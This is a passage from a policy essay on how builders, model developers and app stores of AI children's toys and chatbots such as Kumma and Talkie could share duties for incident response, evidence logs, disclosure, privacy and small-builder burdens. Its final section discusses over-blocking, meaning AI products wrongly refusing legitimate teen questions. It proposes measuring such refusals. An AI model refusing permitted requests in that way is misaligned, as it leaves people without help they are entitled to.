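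3. In an urgent case, the builder stops the harm within 24 hours of the alert, by switching off a feature if it can't repair it. If it misses the deadline, the model developer cuts off access and the host suspends downloads or sales.
4. The builder tells its other model suppliers and hosts at the same time. The notice states what is known and includes the builder's reply, so that an unproven complaint does not become a blacklist.
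5. Affected families receive an explanation within seven days.
6. Within 30 days, the host retests the product and the builder publishes a short account of the cause and the repair.

OpenAI suspended FoloToy within a day of PIRG's report, so 24 hours is realistic for a large supplier. A one-person business may struggle to fix a problem that quickly, but it can turn off a character. Notifying other suppliers and hosts would have mattered for Kumma and Talkie, since Kumma could run on Mistral's model and Talkie stayed on Google Play.

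The logs need early attention because OpenAI soon deletes them, if it keeps them at all. The New Technologies Formation proposed that when a defendant fails to produce logs it should have kept, a court should presume what the logs would have shown. If a component had no way of keeping them, the company held liable could recover its loss from the component's producer. These rules would give both the builder and the model developer a reason to preserve evidence, but they should not be used to justify storing every child's conversations indefinitely.

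A builder's bankruptcy is harder to plan for. An American bankruptcy trustee can usually reject a contract that costs too much to perform, so a builder's promise to keep answering parents may be worth little. The money for that work has to be put out of creditors' reach beforehand. A builder of children's products could buy insurance or a bond that pays another company to handle reports, notify families and shut the product down safely for a year. The builder's model supplier and host would keep their power to intervene, and a court could require anyone who buys the product to take over its open cases too.

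That money would cover safety work rather than compensation. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* suggests pooled compensation for AI harms whose cause is uncertain, and cites the American vaccine injury fund as a precedent. About 60% of that fund's awards come through settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury. A pool could pay the family of a child harmed by an app whose builder is bankrupt, but careful builders would pay for careless ones unless contributions rose with risk.

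### Lessons from cloud computing and software flaws

Cloud companies already publish "shared responsibility models" that divide security duties between them and their customers. Amazon, for example, secures its buildings, hardware and underlying software, while the customer secures its own data, accounts and settings. Amazon does more when the customer buys a more fully managed service. The combined division copies this approach by putting each party's duties in writing and changing them with the kind of service.

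The boundary is less clear for AI. A customer can usually check whether it has left a storage folder open to the public, but a character's flirting may result from the model and the system prompt together. Blycha and colleagues would hold whoever controls a layer of an AI system liable for that layer's failures, which is sensible when a failure comes from a single layer. Cloud customers also suffer directly when their own data leaks, but when a toymaker neglects safety, the harm can fall on a child. The combined division therefore adds a second company to check.

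The handover borrows from coordinated disclosure, the usual way of reporting software flaws. A researcher tells the software's maker privately and allows time for a repair before publishing. If several makers are affected, a coordinator can contact them all. A public flaw normally has a shared reference number, called a CVE. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally publishes after 45 days, whether or not a fix exists.

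Such a long silence would be wrong for Kumma. Secrecy protects software users from attackers who could exploit a flaw before the repair, but a parent who hears about a dangerous toy can put it away. A software flaw also usually behaves the same way each time, while a model may give a harmful answer in only one conversation out of fifty. The retest therefore has to repeat the conversation many times and report how often the harmful answer appears.

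Coordinated disclosure works partly because many software companies promise not to punish researchers who act in good faith. OpenAI, by contrast, bans unsolicited safety testing. The handover would need a similar promise from model developers and app stores, or outsiders like PIRG would take a legal risk by reporting what they found.

### Privacy, competition, small builders and over-blocking

Each extra check can expose a child's data to another company. KGI would limit who gets the age signal and, where possible, use cryptographic methods that prove a user is in an age range without revealing more. But an app that sees a user move from one range to the next still learns roughly when her birthday is. Ansari says that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring how companies train models. The handover reduces this exposure by passing on case numbers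 instead of transcripts, but someone investigating a serious case will eventually have to read a conversation.

Safety checks by app stores and model developers both raise competition problems. KGI notes that a rival app store may not be on a phone during setup, so a law requiring stores to check age then would favour preinstalled stores. Model developers that vet customers may also compete with them. OpenAI sells ChatGPT, so a questionnaire about a new tutoring app would show it a competitor's plans. A developer that vets customers should keep their answers from its product teams, publish its criteria and let rejected applicants appeal to someone outside the company. Without an outside appeal, applicants could not tell whether they were rejected for safety or commercial reasons.

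KGI would spare small builders by limiting legal duties to services that have many users or pose the greatest risks. Risk is the better measure for AI products, because even a small company can pose a serious risk, as FoloToy did by selling to very young children. A recipe app with a thousand adult users could skip most of the combined division, but a toymaker of that size would need to follow it, using free filters and a standard set of tests where it could. Some very small companies would probably stop making AI toys because they couldn't afford the testing. That would be a loss if their products are good, but companies shouldn't sell AI toys to young children without testing them.

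Over-blocking is the hardest of these objections to answer, because every added check, deadline and liability gives companies another reason to refuse a conversation. The retest should therefore include dangerous questions as well as harmless and urgent ones, such as a teenager's questions about contraception or suicidal feelings, and companies should publish how often their products wrongly refuse. Blocking one feature or account is also better than removing an entire app, unless the builder won't cooperate. These measures would make over-blocking visible, but a company would still be more likely to be sued for giving a harmful answer than for refusing to answer.
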